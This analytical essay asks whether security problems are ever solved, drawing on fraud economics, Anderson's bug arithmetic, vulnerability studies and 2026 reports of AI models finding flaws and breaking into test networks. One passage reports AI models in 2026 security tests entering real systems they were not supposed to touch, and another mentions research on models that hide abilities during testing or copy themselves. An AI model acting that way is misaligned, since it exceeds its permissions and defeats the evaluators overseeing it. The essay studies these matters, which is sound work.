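How much fraud a shop should accept depends on its profit margin. Suppose a shop receives a $100 order that might be fraudulent, and would lose what it paid for the goods if it was. A video game company that spends $10 on each copy makes $90 from an honest buyer, so it should accept the order unless the chance of fraud is above 90%. A shop that paid $90 for a games console makes only $10, so it should refuse if the chance is above 10%. According to McKenzie, software sellers tolerate a lot of fraud, while some sellers of expensive hardware hold every first order until they have talked to the buyer.

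These calculations find the best amount of fraud for the company, which may not be the best amount for anyone else. McKenzie sees a place for regulation where companies take risks at other people's expense, as with identity theft. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, for which averages are a poor guide. Some misuse of AI models could do so much harm that no rate of it would be tolerable.

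### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) gave a different reason for thinking some problems have no solution. They called social problems such as street crime "wicked". Nobody can state a wicked problem definitively, work on it has no natural end, and people can judge an answer good or bad but not true or false. At best, society "re-solves" such a problem again and again. *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, a later commentary, attributes this to the complexity of the problems and to the value judgements involved in even describing them.

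Parts of security fit this description. A shop's work on fraud has no natural end, and people with different values will disagree about how many honest customers the shop may turn away, how closely a bank may watch its customers' accounts, and who should bear the losses. The library's login page doesn't fit, because everyone agrees that strangers shouldn't be able to run commands on the database, and a programmer can check whether the patch stops them.

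Rittel and Webber called problems with a clear goal "tame", and one of their examples was a chess player trying to force checkmate in five moves. Howard compared security to chess because chess has an intelligent opponent. So an intelligent opponent doesn't make a problem wicked, and a wicked problem, such as where to build a motorway, may have no opponent in Howard's sense. Anyone who cites Rittel and Webber to support the claim that security problems are managed, never solved, is making a different argument, which would hold even without attackers but doesn't apply to the login page.

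### Whether anyone could prove "never" wrong

Observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, illustrates this with a prediction that a criminal will guess a six-character password, with no date given. A successful guess would prove the prediction right, but nothing could prove it wrong. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but the guess might still come in the sixteenth.

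One result is that security advice piles up, because new attacks can justify adding rules but no observation can justify removing them. Someone who used a different strong random password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which Herley equates to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

"Never solved" has the same weakness if "solved" means safe from all possible attacks, because nobody could recognise such a system by watching it. After each year without a successful attack, a believer in the claim can say that one hasn't come yet. Someone could have said this about the Bramah lock in 1850, and would have been right. The claim can be tested if a proof or a design counts as a solution. A proof would refute it for the threat model the proof covers, and one could test a design by counting how many new systems still have the flaw after ten years. Such a refutation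 could turn out to be wrong. Herley points out that one successful attack is enough to disprove the claim that a defence is sufficient, as happened when Hobbs picked the Bramah lock.

Adding a date to the claim doesn't make it testable unless its terms are also defined. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Herley, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes one of the ten-year predictions that the cryptographer Adi Shamir made in 2002: "Non-crypto security will remain a mess." The ten years are long over, but nobody can check the prediction without first deciding what counts as a mess.

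Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the claim should make a visible difference. The condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" makes the claim untestable, because after any failed attack one can say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. Someone who thinks that jailbreaks will never be solved could instead predict that, until the end of 2030, any team of ten specialists with a month of ordinary access will find a universal jailbreak for each new model from the leading companies. A single model that withstood such a team would disprove this prediction, but it wouldn't show that jailbreaks had been solved, since the team might have succeeded with another week.

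## Safety and security: accidents and attacks

Safety is protection against unintended harm, while security is protection against harm that somebody is trying to cause. A roof leak onto the college library's server is a safety problem, and a thief breaking into the server is a security problem. The claim that problems are managed and never solved is made only about security.

### How engineers draw the line

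*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) compares the separate definitions of safety and security in international standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which means keeping it secret, unaltered and accessible to the people entitled to it. A 1998 standard, cited in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK (*Safety (glossary)*, 2024), defines safety as the expectation that a system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", but attackers look for conditions outside those defined.

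Safety engineers don't promise perfection either. A bridge that meets its standard could still collapse, and its builders accept that small risk, much as a shop accepts some fraud. But the bridge's risk stays roughly the same as long as someone maintains it, while the shop's fraud rate may double next month because a criminal has found a new method.

Safety and security developed as separate fields. Bieder and Pettersen Gould, in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, describe safety as a long-standing concern of industries such as energy, chemicals and transport. Security mostly meant defending the state against foreign powers until the Cold War ended, and it was a minor concern for civilian industries until the attacks of 11 September 2001. At airports, security screeners and safety staff still have different training and equipment. Safety researchers try to publish as much as possible,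 while security researchers may have to keep their results confidential.

Many languages use one word for both safety and security. Turiba's *Security and Risk Management Vocabulary* (2023) translates the Norwegian *sikkerhet* as "security" and, in the sense of protection against personal danger, as "safety". Chinese uses *anquan* for both. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to use *anquan* only for safety and to call security *anbao*, a word people already use for guarding staff and buildings.

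Zhao worries that using one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security makes some questions easy to miss. Suppose a company claims that its self-driving car has a remedy for every hazard its engineers identified. An attacker could defeat that claim by getting past the check on software updates and installing an update that changes how readily the car reacts to what its sensors detect. Reviewers who call everything *anquan* might ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask for evidence that the update check works.

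Some engineers distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm instead of by intent. *Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017) defines safety as the system not harming the world, and security as the world not harming the system. Direction and intent usually give the same classification, but not always. A river flooding a server room is a security problem by direction, because the world harms the system, but a safety problem by intent, because nobody meant to cause harm. When a criminal gets an AI model to write ransomware, that is a security problem by intent but a safety problem by direction, because the model helps to cause harm and is itself unharmed. Intent is the better guide here, because the claim that security problems are never solved depends on there being an adversary.

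Intent alone is a little too broad to separate security from safety. A technician who switches off a noisy alarm does it on purpose, but doesn't want an accident. Jore (2017), in *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety*, draws the line at malice instead.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Most engineers expect their machines to fail by accident. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham call a machine that fails this way Murphy's computer, after the saying that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. An opponent controls Satan's computer, and its answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

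One of their examples is a British bank that wanted its cash machines to work at night, when its main computer was busy. The bank stored each customer's PIN on the card's magnetic strip in encrypted form, and the cash machine compared it with the PIN the customer typed. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-writing machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and took the other customer's money. Accidental damage to the strip would almost never change one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact, but the criminal could do it every time, and he taught others how.

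Needham had made this kind of mistake himself. In 1978 he and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, that let two people confirm each other's identity over a network. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read.

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back her number and a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
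3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Alice could have read Bob's number, so Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe found the flaw. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on. Bob replies with a number encrypted for Alice. Charlie can't read it, but he forwards it to Alice, who thinks it comes from him. She decrypts it and returns the number encrypted for Charlie, who passes it to Bob. Bob now believes that Charlie is Alice. Anderson and Needham compare the attack to beating a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two at once and copying each one's moves to the other.

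The repair is to put the names in the messages. Bob's reply then contains his name, and Alice, who expected Charlie's, stops.

A noisy line would sometimes garble these messages, but it would practically never decrypt one, encrypt it for a different person and deliver it at the right moment. So Needham and Schroeder could learn almost nothing from years of trouble-free use about whether Charlie could cheat. Anderson and Needham describe a similar protocol whose flaw took twelve years to find. They write that designers can check for old mistakes, but that every so often someone invents a new one.

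### Why calculations based on chance break down

Suppose one input in ten million makes a program fail. If the program receives a million ordinary requests a day, it will fail about once every ten days. If each failure costs $1,000, the average cost is $100 a day, which the company may well accept. The company probably won't have found the fault before release, because a million random tests would have missed it about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would have required about 30 million tests.

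An attacker who knows a bad input can send it a thousand times in a morning and cost the company $1 million. The program and the proportion of bad inputs are the same, but requests no longer arrive at random.

The attacker first has to find the input that makes the program fail, and how long this takes depends on what he can see. Suppose the input is one of the ten million possible seven-digit codes. If the program only shows whether it has failed, he needs about five million guesses on average, which takes 14 hours at 100 guesses a second. If it also shows how many of the leading digits are right, he can work out one digit at a time and needs at most 70 guesses. Once one person has found the code, anyone can use it.

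Repairs also help less against attackers than against accidents. Suppose the program has 100 faults like this one, which together cause ten failures a day. If the programmers fix 90 of them, ordinary users will see one failure a day. But an attacker who knows one of the remaining ten faults can still exploit it as often as before.

Engineers often deal with rare failures by adding a second guard. Suppose two filters check every message, and each misses one bad message in 10,000. The chance that both miss is

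P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters each miss one bad message in 10,000, and their misses are independent, a bad message has a one in 100 million chance of getting past both. With a million bad messages a day, each filter alone would miss about 100 a day, but one would get past both only about every 100 days.

A spammer searches for messages that get through instead of drawing them at random. There are far more than 100 million possible messages, so some will almost certainly get past both filters, and once he finds one, both probabilities in the formula are 1 for him. The search may also take fewer than 100 million tries. If he can test each filter separately, and can beat one with a misspelling and the other with a picture, he needs about 10,000 tries for each, or 20,000 in total, as long as the two tricks don't interfere with each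 other.

Independence can fail in accidents too. If the company trained both filters on the same examples, the second might miss one in 100 of the messages that the first misses. The two together would then miss one message in a million, 100 times as many as the simple calculation predicts. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure, as when a flood stops both the main pump and the spare. Engineers can look for causes like floods in advance, but an attacker is a common cause who searches for a weakness that both filters share.

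*The Notion of Security Risk*, a book chapter on technical standards, objects to using the safety engineers' definition of risk in security because probability doesn't belong there. In its code of practice on cyber security and safety, the IET, a British engineering institution, lists differences over how to assess likelihood among the obstacles to joint work between the two fields.

Probability is still useful in security. An insurer with thousands of customers can estimate how many of them will have a break-in next year, and calculating how much to spend on security requires such an estimate. But the estimate reflects what attackers do now, and it can go out of date the week someone publishes a new method.

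*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with a message from Alice to Bob. To detect noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. If the checksum is 32 bits long, a randomly garbled message will match it about once in 4.3 billion times. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can change the message and attach a new checksum that matches it, and Bob will notice nothing. Probabilities become reliable again when the defender supplies the randomness.

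If Alice and Bob share a secret key, Alice can attach a code to her message that depends on both the message and the key. Eve may know how the method works, but without the key she has to guess the code. If the code is 128 bits long, each guess has about a one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. Those odds hold however clever she is, as long as nobody steals the key or finds a flaw in the method. The library's random password resets work similarly.

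### Objections to the distinction

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks engineers make too much of intent. Her chapter in the book by Bieder and Pettersen Gould is titled "Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin". If a chemical plant explodes, the damage is the same whether or not anyone intended it, and investigators may never find out whether anyone did. Engineers can change the plant's design but have little influence over who attacks it.

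Leveson therefore proposes one method for both accidents and attacks. Engineers first list the losses they can't accept, then the states of the system that could lead to those losses. Next they look for commands, from a person or a machine, that could put the system into such a state. Finally they ask why such a command might be given. They consider attacks only at this last step, as additional possible reasons.

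Leveson's example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by making them spin too fast. The dangerous command was to speed up when the centrifuges were already at full speed. A controller might give that command because a sensor had broken or an attacker had sent false readings. A mechanical speed limiter would prevent the damage in either case. Leveson reports that the method did better than traditional ones in all of roughly a hundred comparisons.

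This is a strong argument about design. Like the patch to the library's login page, the limiter doesn't depend on a list of attacks, and an attacker who has only the software can't get around it. The argument is weaker when engineers can't remove a danger and have to decide which causes to ignore. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes might rely on two wheel-speed sensors. Both sensors will very rarely give the same false reading in the same second by accident, but an attacker who can falsify one reading can perhaps falsify both. Engineers who use Leveson's method would have one list of causes for safety and security, but would still need to rank accidental and deliberate causes in different ways.

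Safety and security can also conflict. A fire officer wants a library's back door to open easily from the inside, while the person in charge of preventing theft wants it locked. In Zhao's examples from machinery, emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic links improve safety but also give attackers new ways in.

A different objection is that people adapt to safety measures too. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a plant operator who finds a checklist tedious may tick the boxes without looking. They adapt as an attacker would, but without wanting to defeat the measure, which usually limits the damage. A driver who starts to feel unsafe, for example, slows down. Still, the accident rate before a rule may be a poor guide to the rate after it, even when nobody is malicious.

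Attacks often begin with an accident. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. In one system for prepaid electricity, customers bought a token and took it home to their meter. The designers had protected the amount of credit on the token but forgot to protect the price per unit. Once somebody noticed this mistake, people could make tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent, and the meter would run almost for ever.

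Even a fault that goes away by itself can help an attacker who is willing to wait. Suppose a building's alarm is out of order for one hour a year. A fire that starts at a random time has a one in 8,760 chance of starting in that hour, but a burglar who can see that the alarm is off will choose that hour.

Attacks can also cause accidents. *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* (StJohn-Green, 2019) discusses the first reported cyber-attack on a safety instrumented system, the equipment that brings an industrial plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The engineers' argument that such a plant is safe depends on this equipment working, so an attacker who tampers with it invalidates the argument. StJohn-Green concludes that safety and security staff have to work together. They can do so and still distinguish accidents from attacks, since the difference between an attacker and a random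 fault is the reason the safety engineers' calculations need correcting.

### How people use the two words for AI

AI researchers have never agreed on one meaning for "safety" or "security". According to Lin and colleagues, the term "AI safety" became prominent from the mid-2000s among people who used it to mean protecting humanity from future systems with superhuman abilities, and who were not mainly concerned with human attackers. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others, focused on accidents in machine learning, such as harmful side effects of a system's actions, and treated protection against malicious people as a separate but closely related field. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* included malicious use in safety and reserved "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks.

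A criminal's use of a model to write ransomware is therefore a safety problem under the 2025 report's definition but not under the 2016 paper's. The disagreement matters because misuse is one of the main things people want to prevent.

Lin and colleagues want to return to separating safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training has a safety problem, while one that can be tricked into writing malicious code has a security problem. This distinction works well for jailbreaks but less well for a person who asks an innocent-looking question and uses the correct answer to hurt someone, because he intends harm but hasn't attacked the chatbot. They place deliberate misuse under security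 anyway, which fits their emphasis on intent better than it fits their definition.

*Security-First AI* (2025) also separates safety from security, but gives safety a much longer list of tasks, including transparent decisions, accountability and agreement with human values. Safety defined this way covers nearly everything that could go wrong with AI apart from attacks and corruption of the system, and it is hard to see how any single method could deal with all of it.

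Developers need methods from both safety and security, however the two are defined. Xiangyu Qi and others argue this in a 2024 preprint cited by Lin and colleagues, and note that the aviation and nuclear power industries often distinguish protection against accidents from protection against malicious acts. Attackers can disable a safety measure such as a content filter, so safety partly depends on security. The two goals can also conflict, since training a model to withstand attacks may make it behave worse with ordinary users.

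It is also unclear what should count as safe. Zhao, drawing on work by the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, distinguishes "safe AI" from the safe use of AI, and argues that reviewers should judge the whole system where people use it. A model that explains how to break into a network may be acceptable inside a security-testing firm but dangerous on a public website, even though its weights are the same. Testers who examine only the model can measure how often it refuses, but not how much harm its answers will do.

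The British government has used both "safety" and "security" in the name of the same institute. According to Zhao, the government announced the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety, to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025 it announced that it would rename the institute the AI Security Institute, and made national security and criminal misuse central to the institute's mission. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), described the change as a move to "a clearer, more focused remit".

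The institute still studies models that cause trouble without an attacker, although its new name, read in the engineers' sense, suggests it would have stopped. Beaumont's review of the year includes a test for early signs that models can copy themselves, experiments on detecting models that hide their abilities during testing, and joint alignment research with Google DeepMind. The institute also looked for universal jailbreaks that year. The name indicates the government's priorities, but the projects show that the institute works on both accidents and attacks.

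### A test that doesn't depend on motive

One can often avoid arguing over the words "safety" and "security" by asking whether the failure rate would change if someone learned how the defence works. A sea wall fails no more often after the engineers publish the plans. A checksum fails to detect tampering by an attacker who knows how to recalculate it, but a code that uses a secret key fails no more often when its method is known. If the failure rate would stay the same, past failures are a fair guide to future ones, as long as conditions stay the same. Otherwise, they show only how the defence has done against the people who have tried so far.

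Whether a system faces human adversaries helps decide what to keep secret. A football team that does the same thing every time will lose. But scriptjunkie writes that engineers without human adversaries gain nothing by hiding their safety measures, and that a flight crew should do its checks the same way every time.

The test misses some cases, such as bacteria, which become resistant to an antibiotic without learning how it works. The "someone" could also be an AI system, if it can work against its own safeguards. For most purposes, though, the test separates cases that have the same failure rate. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine in one answer out of 1,000 and complies with one harmful request out of 1,000. A patient who learns how the chatbot goes wrong will try to avoid the wrong answer, so the first rate will stay the same or fall. The second rate can rise, because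 a criminal who learns which wording worked will use it every time.

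## The argument for permanence, premise by premise

The argument that security problems are never solved has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers keep a motive to attack.
2. Attackers learn from each defence and change their methods.
3. Systems never run out of weaknesses.
4. No defence is dominant, so attackers can always gain by adapting.
5. Therefore the contest between attackers and defenders does not end.

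### Whether the conclusion follows

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises as stated. A system could have endless weaknesses that each cost more to find than an attacker could gain from them. The attacker would still want what the system holds, but would have no reason to look for a way in. The third premise has to say that systems never run out of weaknesses worth exploiting. This claim is harder to defend because it depends on prices as well as on software.

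The fourth premise rules out a single defence that deals with every weakness, including the ones nobody has found yet. Such a defence would end the contest even if the supply of weaknesses were endless, as the third premise holds.

With the third premise amended, it follows that the contest never ends, but this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. It holds whether break-ins happen once a century or every day. It is also about whole systems, so a particular way in, such as SQL injection, can still close for good.

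### Motive, and the attacks that never come

The first premise seems sound. Banks hold money and governments hold secrets, and some people will always want them. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but probably won't fundamentally change their goals.

Wanting money doesn't give an attacker reason to carry out every attack that might get it. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many choose bad passwords and ignore security advice. Security engineers often say a defence is only as strong as its weakest link. If attackers exploited every weak link, they would have robbed nearly everyone by now.

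Florêncio and Herley answer that most attackers target crowds. These attackers don't know in advance which users a method will work on, and they pay for every attempt, so the method must be profitable on average. One of their examples is a user whose password is her dog's name. Suppose it takes $2 worth of work to find out the name of a person's dog, one person in 1,000 uses it as a bank password, and a thief can take $500 from each account he opens. A million attempts would cost him $2 million and bring in $500,000. The user may go unharmed all her life because the other 999 people in every 1,000 make the attack unprofitable.

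Software flaws show a similar pattern. Jay Jacobs and three colleagues looked at 76,000 flaws found between 2009 and 2018, and attackers had exploited 4,183 of them, according to OODA Loop's *Only 5.5% of all vulnerabilities are ever exploited in the wild* (2019). Quick patching can't explain the low share, because Jacobs also found that organisations patched only about 10% of newly found flaws each month, as Axios' *Why hackers ignore most security flaws* (2019) reports. The count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, so the true share is higher than 5.5%, but it would have to be many times higher for attackers to be using most of the flaws available to them.

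This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that because a weakness exists, somebody will exploit it. Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* draws the practical lesson that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it pays, so they don't need to be invulnerable. The reply is much less comforting to someone with a determined enemy. A spy who wants one ministry's files doesn't care about the average return across many targets, and may be willing to spend $100,000 on a single attempt.

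It also depends on what attacks cost. If an AI agent could find out a dog's name for ten cents, the million attempts would cost $100,000 and bring in $500,000. Alice would then be in danger, although her password and the thief's motive hadn't changed.

Something like this may have started in 2026. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said he expected a rise soon, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit, on a huge scale, old vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for too long (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later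 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that none of them used a new kind of weakness. Some of the rise may come from criminals who were already active and have switched to AI tools, so it doesn't show how much the total number of attacks has grown. But cheaper attacks on old weaknesses are what Florêncio and Herley's reasoning would lead one to expect.

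### Learning costs money too

The history of network security supports the second premise. In November 1988 a program called the Morris worm infected about 10% of the computers then on the internet. Organisations responded with firewalls, which restrict the traffic in and out of a network, and with antivirus software. *How Big Data and Network Monitoring Can Restore the Advantage to Defenders* describes what followed as an arms race in which attackers disguised their malware and looked for new ways through firewalls.

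But attackers who want money learn to beat a defence only when it pays. Suppose a gang makes $1 million a year from a large group of email users, and 5% of them install a new filter that blocks the gang's emails. The gang loses $50,000 a year, so it won't spend $200,000 on research into the filter. If 80% install the filter, the gang loses $800,000 a year, and the research is worth the cost. A defence can therefore look strong for years because few people use it, then fail soon after it becomes popular.

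Attackers would often gain nothing by learning new methods, because the old ones still work. During security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models from four large companies got into real systems they were not supposed to touch. In most cases, Martin writes, they used basic methods such as exposed login details. Criminals do make an effort when it is worthwhile, though. Jacobs and colleagues found published attack code for only half of the exploited flaws they counted, so attackers had to write their own for the rest.

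*How Big Data and Network Monitoring Can Restore the Advantage to Defenders* raises a different difficulty for the attacker. Once he is inside a network, he has to avoid notice at every step, because the defender needs to notice him only once. This reverses the imbalance people often describe, in which a defender has to stop every attack while the attacker needs to find only one gap. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and each has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, the attacker gets through unnoticed only 12% of the time.

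The attacker can learn here as well. If he works out how to cut the risk at each step to 1%, he gets through 82% of the time. To do that, he needs to know what the defender treats as unusual, and trial and error may get him thrown out of the network several times. Monitoring doesn't prevent him from learning, but it makes learning slower and harder, which may be enough against a thief with other targets.

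### Anderson's million bugs

*Computer Security*, the essay that compared networks to cities, supported the third premise by arguing that most security problems come from buggy software and that nobody knows how to write software without bugs. Anderson turned this into a calculation in *Why Information Security is Hard*. He imagined a product like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each surfacing on average once in a billion hours of testing. The attacker works for the IRA and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The army's defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours of testing a year.

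With a million bugs in the product, one of them surfaces about every 1,000 hours, so the attacker finds about one a year. The chance that the defender finds any particular bug in t hours is

1 − e^(−t/1,000,000,000)

which is about 1% for ten million hours. He therefore finds about 10,000 bugs in the year. Anderson's paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, but the defender would need 100 million hours for that.

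The defender has found 10,000 times as many bugs as the attacker, but there is still a 99% chance that he has missed the one the attacker found. After ten years the attacker has about ten bugs, and the defender has probably found only one of them. Anderson concluded that an attacker with modest resources can break into anything large and complex.

Anderson considered several reasons the attacker's advantage might not hold. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker can still succeed by using 100 people instead of one. A single change, such as a new compiler (the program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions), might remove every bug of a certain type. Or the part of the system that security depends on could be small enough for its makers to find all the bugs in it. Anderson didn't expect big software companies to make it that small soon, because doing so would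 make work harder for the outside developers whose applications help sell the product.

Another way out is far more testing. If the defender tests for ten billion hours, each bug has a one in 22,000 chance (e^(−10)) of going unnoticed, and about 45 of the million remain.

| Defender's hours | Bugs left | Chance that an attacker with 1,000 hours finds one | Chance that an attacker with 10 million hours finds one |
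|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 990,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 billion | 368,000 | 31% | Almost 100% |
| 5 billion | 6,700 | 0.7% | Almost 100% |
| 10 billion | 45 | 0.005% | 36% |
| 15 billion | 0.3 on average | Under 0.0001% | 0.3% |

After ten billion hours of testing, the attacker with a day job will almost surely fail. An attacker with as many hours as Anderson gave the army still has a 36% chance of success, but five billion more hours of testing would reduce that to 0.3%. Computers can do the testing, and about 1.1 million of them could complete ten billion hours in a year. That would have been an absurd amount of testing in 2001, when Anderson wrote, but machine time has become much cheaper since then.

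The result depends heavily on the assumption that all the bugs are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that the easiest bugs surface once in a million hours and the hardest once in a trillion, with equal numbers at each factor of ten in between. After ten billion hours of testing, about 290,000 bugs remain, nearly all of them hard to find. The attacker with 1,000 hours still has only about a one in 140 chance of finding one, but the attacker with ten million hours finds about 72. Under either assumption, heavy testing keeps out the amateur, but it keeps out a rich attacker only if few of the bugs are much harder to find than the rest.

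New code matters at least as much. Suppose again that all bugs are equally hard to find, and that programmers add 50,000 new ones a year. If the company tests each year's code for ten billion hours before releasing it, two or three of that year's bugs remain. If it instead releases code as soon as it is written and does the same ten billion hours of testing a year on the product in use, the number of bugs settles at about 5,000, the level at which testers find bugs as fast as programmers add them. An attacker who spends ten million hours testing would then find about 50.

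The textbook chapter *Conclusions* states that systems now "evolve and accumulate features without limit". If that is right, weaknesses may never run out in practice. But systems grow this way partly because customers want new features and companies want to sell them quickly, and a company that cared enough about security could add features more slowly.

### Looking for signs that bugs run out

Ozment and Schechter tested for depletion in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They traced each reported vulnerability to the version that introduced it, across fifteen versions and seven and a half years. At the end of the study, 61% of the code predated it and had not changed since, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities also predated it. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over the years,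 as they would if the vulnerabilities were running out. But the decline was slow. The old vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years from the start of the study. In 2004, Eric Rescorla had looked for a similar decline in several other products and found little sign of one.

A falling rate of reports could also mean that people had stopped looking, or that the remaining flaws were too hard to find with the methods of the time. Later events suggest the second explanation was at least partly right.

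*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 working attacks on flaws, most of them unknown to the public. The flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. Outsiders found and published only about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a given year. This matches Anderson's example, in which the defenders find many bugs but seldom the ones the attacker has. The data come from a time when people did most of the searching, and a country with a secret stockpile could expect to keep most of it from one year to the next.

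In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source groups early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, so it was there during the period Ozment and Schechter studied.

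Later that month Mozilla reported that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. A search with an earlier Anthropic model had found 22. Mozilla argued in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that a browser has a finite number of defects and that it was becoming possible to find them all. This directly contradicts the third premise, and it comes from an organization that has spent many years on the side Anderson's calculation puts at a disadvantage.

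Mozilla is right that any single version of Firefox has a finite number of defects. But the jump from 22 to 271 defects shows that the first search was a poor guide to how many were left. This looks more like the case with easy and hard bugs, where a better searcher finds bugs that a weaker one would almost never find. Mozilla's claim would have better support if a stronger model searched the same code and found very little. Firefox also gets a new version about every four weeks, so Mozilla has to keep searching, although it can at least do so before each release.

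Large numbers of fixes are similarly hard to interpret. Horne said that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month. Those patches might have removed a large share of the remaining flaws or only a small one. The only way to tell is to see whether the same amount of searching finds fewer flaws next year.

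### The PHP flaws and the Zero Energy test

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws that let a stranger run programs on a website's server. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that the flaws had been there for more than a decade. Researchers had noticed several of the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could see how to exploit them. The security firm Calif then built working attacks with help from AI.

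That history complicates any attempt to count weaknesses. The code didn't change between 2024 and 2026, but bugs that had been harmless in practice became dangerous because somebody found out how to use them. In Anderson's terms, the share of bugs that affect security can rise without the defender noticing.

The case also shows that Anderson's searchers are more independent than real ones. In his example, a defender with ten million hours has a 1% chance of finding the attacker's bug. Calif found the first PHP flaw in August, and *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a team at Wiz, Google's security company, found the flaws independently a few weeks later. Both teams had used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, among other tools. If everyone searches with similar models, they will tend to find the same bugs. Defenders are then more likely to fix an attacker's bug, but a flaw may not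 stay secret while they prepare the patch. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone was attacking servers four days before the patches came out. Whittaker thinks these attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

The defenders did fairly well. They had quietly given the patches to the largest hosting companies beforehand, and the mass break-ins that Whittaker had expected didn't happen. But *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes hackers with links to China who compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network connected to the US government, the sort of target for which good average results matter little. At the end of October many servers still lacked the patch. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that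 reopened the route the patches had closed.

Calif didn't think AI was about to exhaust the supply of bugs. It said its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and that no model could yet find every bug with simple prompts.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a harder test, an imitation company network called Zero Energy that followed many of the recommended security practices. The institute's staff had spent five months building the network with a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had none. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra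 ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

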